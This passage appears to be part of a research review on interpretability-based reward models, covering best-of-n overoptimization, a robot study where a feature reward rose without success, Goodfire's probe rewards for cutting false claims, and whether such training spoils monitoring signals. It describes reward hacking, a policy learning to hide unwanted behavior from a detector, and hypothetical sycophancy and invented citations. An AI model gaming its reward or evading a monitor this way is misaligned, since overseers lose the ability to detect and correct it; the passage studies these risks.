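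The most direct test of overoptimization used reward models to choose the best of n answers. As the policy moved further from its starting point, the ordinary reward model's score diverged from a reference model's score, while the new reward model's score continued to track it. This result supports the new method, but sparsity may not explain it, because the method changes several things at once.

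The factors are also harder to interpret than the design suggests. Duan and colleagues report that seven families of factors recur in every setting they tried, but their table shows three of the seven missing from at least one setting. One recurring family is labeled as compliance with unsafe requests. Since no weight can be negative, such a factor can only raise a score or leave it unchanged. Either the label is wrong, the factor has no useful role, or the model rewards unsafe answers.

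### A reward that rose without improving results

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a study from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that sparse features clearly failed as a reward. The researchers applied a sparse autoencoder to Octo-Base, a network that controls a simulated robot. Some features tracked the task and its stages, and in a small pilot they were associated with success. The researchers then scored candidate movement sequences by these features and had the robot carry out the highest-scoring ones.

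This raised the feature reward well above that of randomly chosen movements, but the robot succeeded in only one of four trials. Octo-Base succeeded in all four on its own. Choosing movements at random, or by random features, also gave one success in four.

Four trials are too few to measure how harmful the method is. Random choices did equally badly, which suggests that replacing Octo-Base's own movements caused much of the damage. Even so, selecting for features associated with success raised the reward substantially without any visible benefit. The study involved no training and no human preferences, so it is only indirect evidence about reward models for chatbots.

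Other learned rewards for robots have similar problems. *CriticHack* (2026) trained robot policies to open a drawer. Three learned rewards increased successes but also increased failures in which the robot handled the wrong object. Training on actual task completion raised success at least as much without increasing those failures.

### Rewarding a model through internal features

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, report a more successful use of internal features. They wanted to reduce false claims in long answers by Gemma-3-12B. Checking every claim with a web search during training would have been expensive, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro check a set of examples and trained probes to predict its verdicts from Gemma's activations. The method has four steps.

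1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false.
2. When the second probe flags a claim, the policy decides whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a response.
3. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the response. One probe on this copy grades retractions and another grades corrections.
4. The reward is the probe's grade multiplied by scores for legibility and for staying on topic, which the original Gemma also provides.

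The study tests whether a signal from internal features stays useful when a policy trains on it, though its reward model isn't additive. The probes are small attention networks, and the reward is a product, so an illegible correction gets little reward even if its probe grade is high. In a sum, a high grade could make up for poor legibility.

The full system reduced false claims by 58%, but only 10 percentage points came from training the policy. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into an answer while the policy was still writing it, which keeps later sentences from building on the error. The remaining 13 came from the corrections themselves. The system also samples 32 responses to each flagged claim and uses the probes to help choose one. Without inserted corrections, the reduction was 31%, about the same as the untrained model achieved with monitoring and inserted corrections.

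On its own, the policy made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original model, so it didn't get these results by making fewer claims. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs, Gemini chose the policy's answers 50.9% of the time. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, whereas the researchers estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,000. Gemini both labeled the probes' training data and judged the final results, so systematic errors in its fact-checking could affect both, though the researchers also checked results by hand.

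### Whether training spoils the signal

Critics argue that training a model on an interpretability signal eventually makes the signal unreliable, because the model can learn to keep an unwanted behavior in a form the detector misses. Developers would then lose a tool they also need to monitor the finished model.

Goodfire replies in an accompanying post, *Features as Rewards*, that its design avoids this problem. The reward probes read a frozen copy of Gemma instead of the policy's own activations, so the policy can raise its reward only by writing different text. The scores for legibility and relevance also discourage strange text that happens to get a high grade.

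To test this, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on the trained policy's own activations. The probes picked out successful corrections and retractions about as well as they did on the frozen copy. Goodfire concludes that the policy could change its behavior more easily than its representations, but calls the result "only a first data point". It comes from a single run of about 360 training steps, so it shows only that a signal can remain useful after moderate training. The researchers accept that further optimization could change the result.

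The critics' concern is strongest when developers read the reward from inside the policy they are training. Each update then changes both the text and the activations that produce the reward, so a feature can stop measuring what its label describes. A separate, frozen reward model avoids this problem because it computes the same features for the same text throughout training. This includes an additive reward model such as SARM if developers freeze it before they train the policy.

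Freezing the reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization, though. The small reward models in the 2022 experiments were also separate from the policy, and the policies still exploited them. An additive reward model's labels come from answers written before training, and they may not fit the answers that the policy learns to write. Developers can guard against this by keeping some signals out of the reward and using them only for checks. Prasad and colleagues kept the probes that flag false claims out of the reward. In the trained policy's answers, about 85% of the claims that these probes flagged were false, but the probes flagged only 56% of all false claims.

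An additive reward also lets developers see which features drive the score during training. If the average score rises by 2 points and "agrees with the user" accounts for 1.5 of them, they can pause training, lower that feature's weight and resume. An opaque reward model would show only the 2-point rise. But this works only for faults that have their own feature. If the policy began inventing sources, "cites a source" might add just as much to the score as it would if the sources were real, and someone would have to look up the citations to notice.
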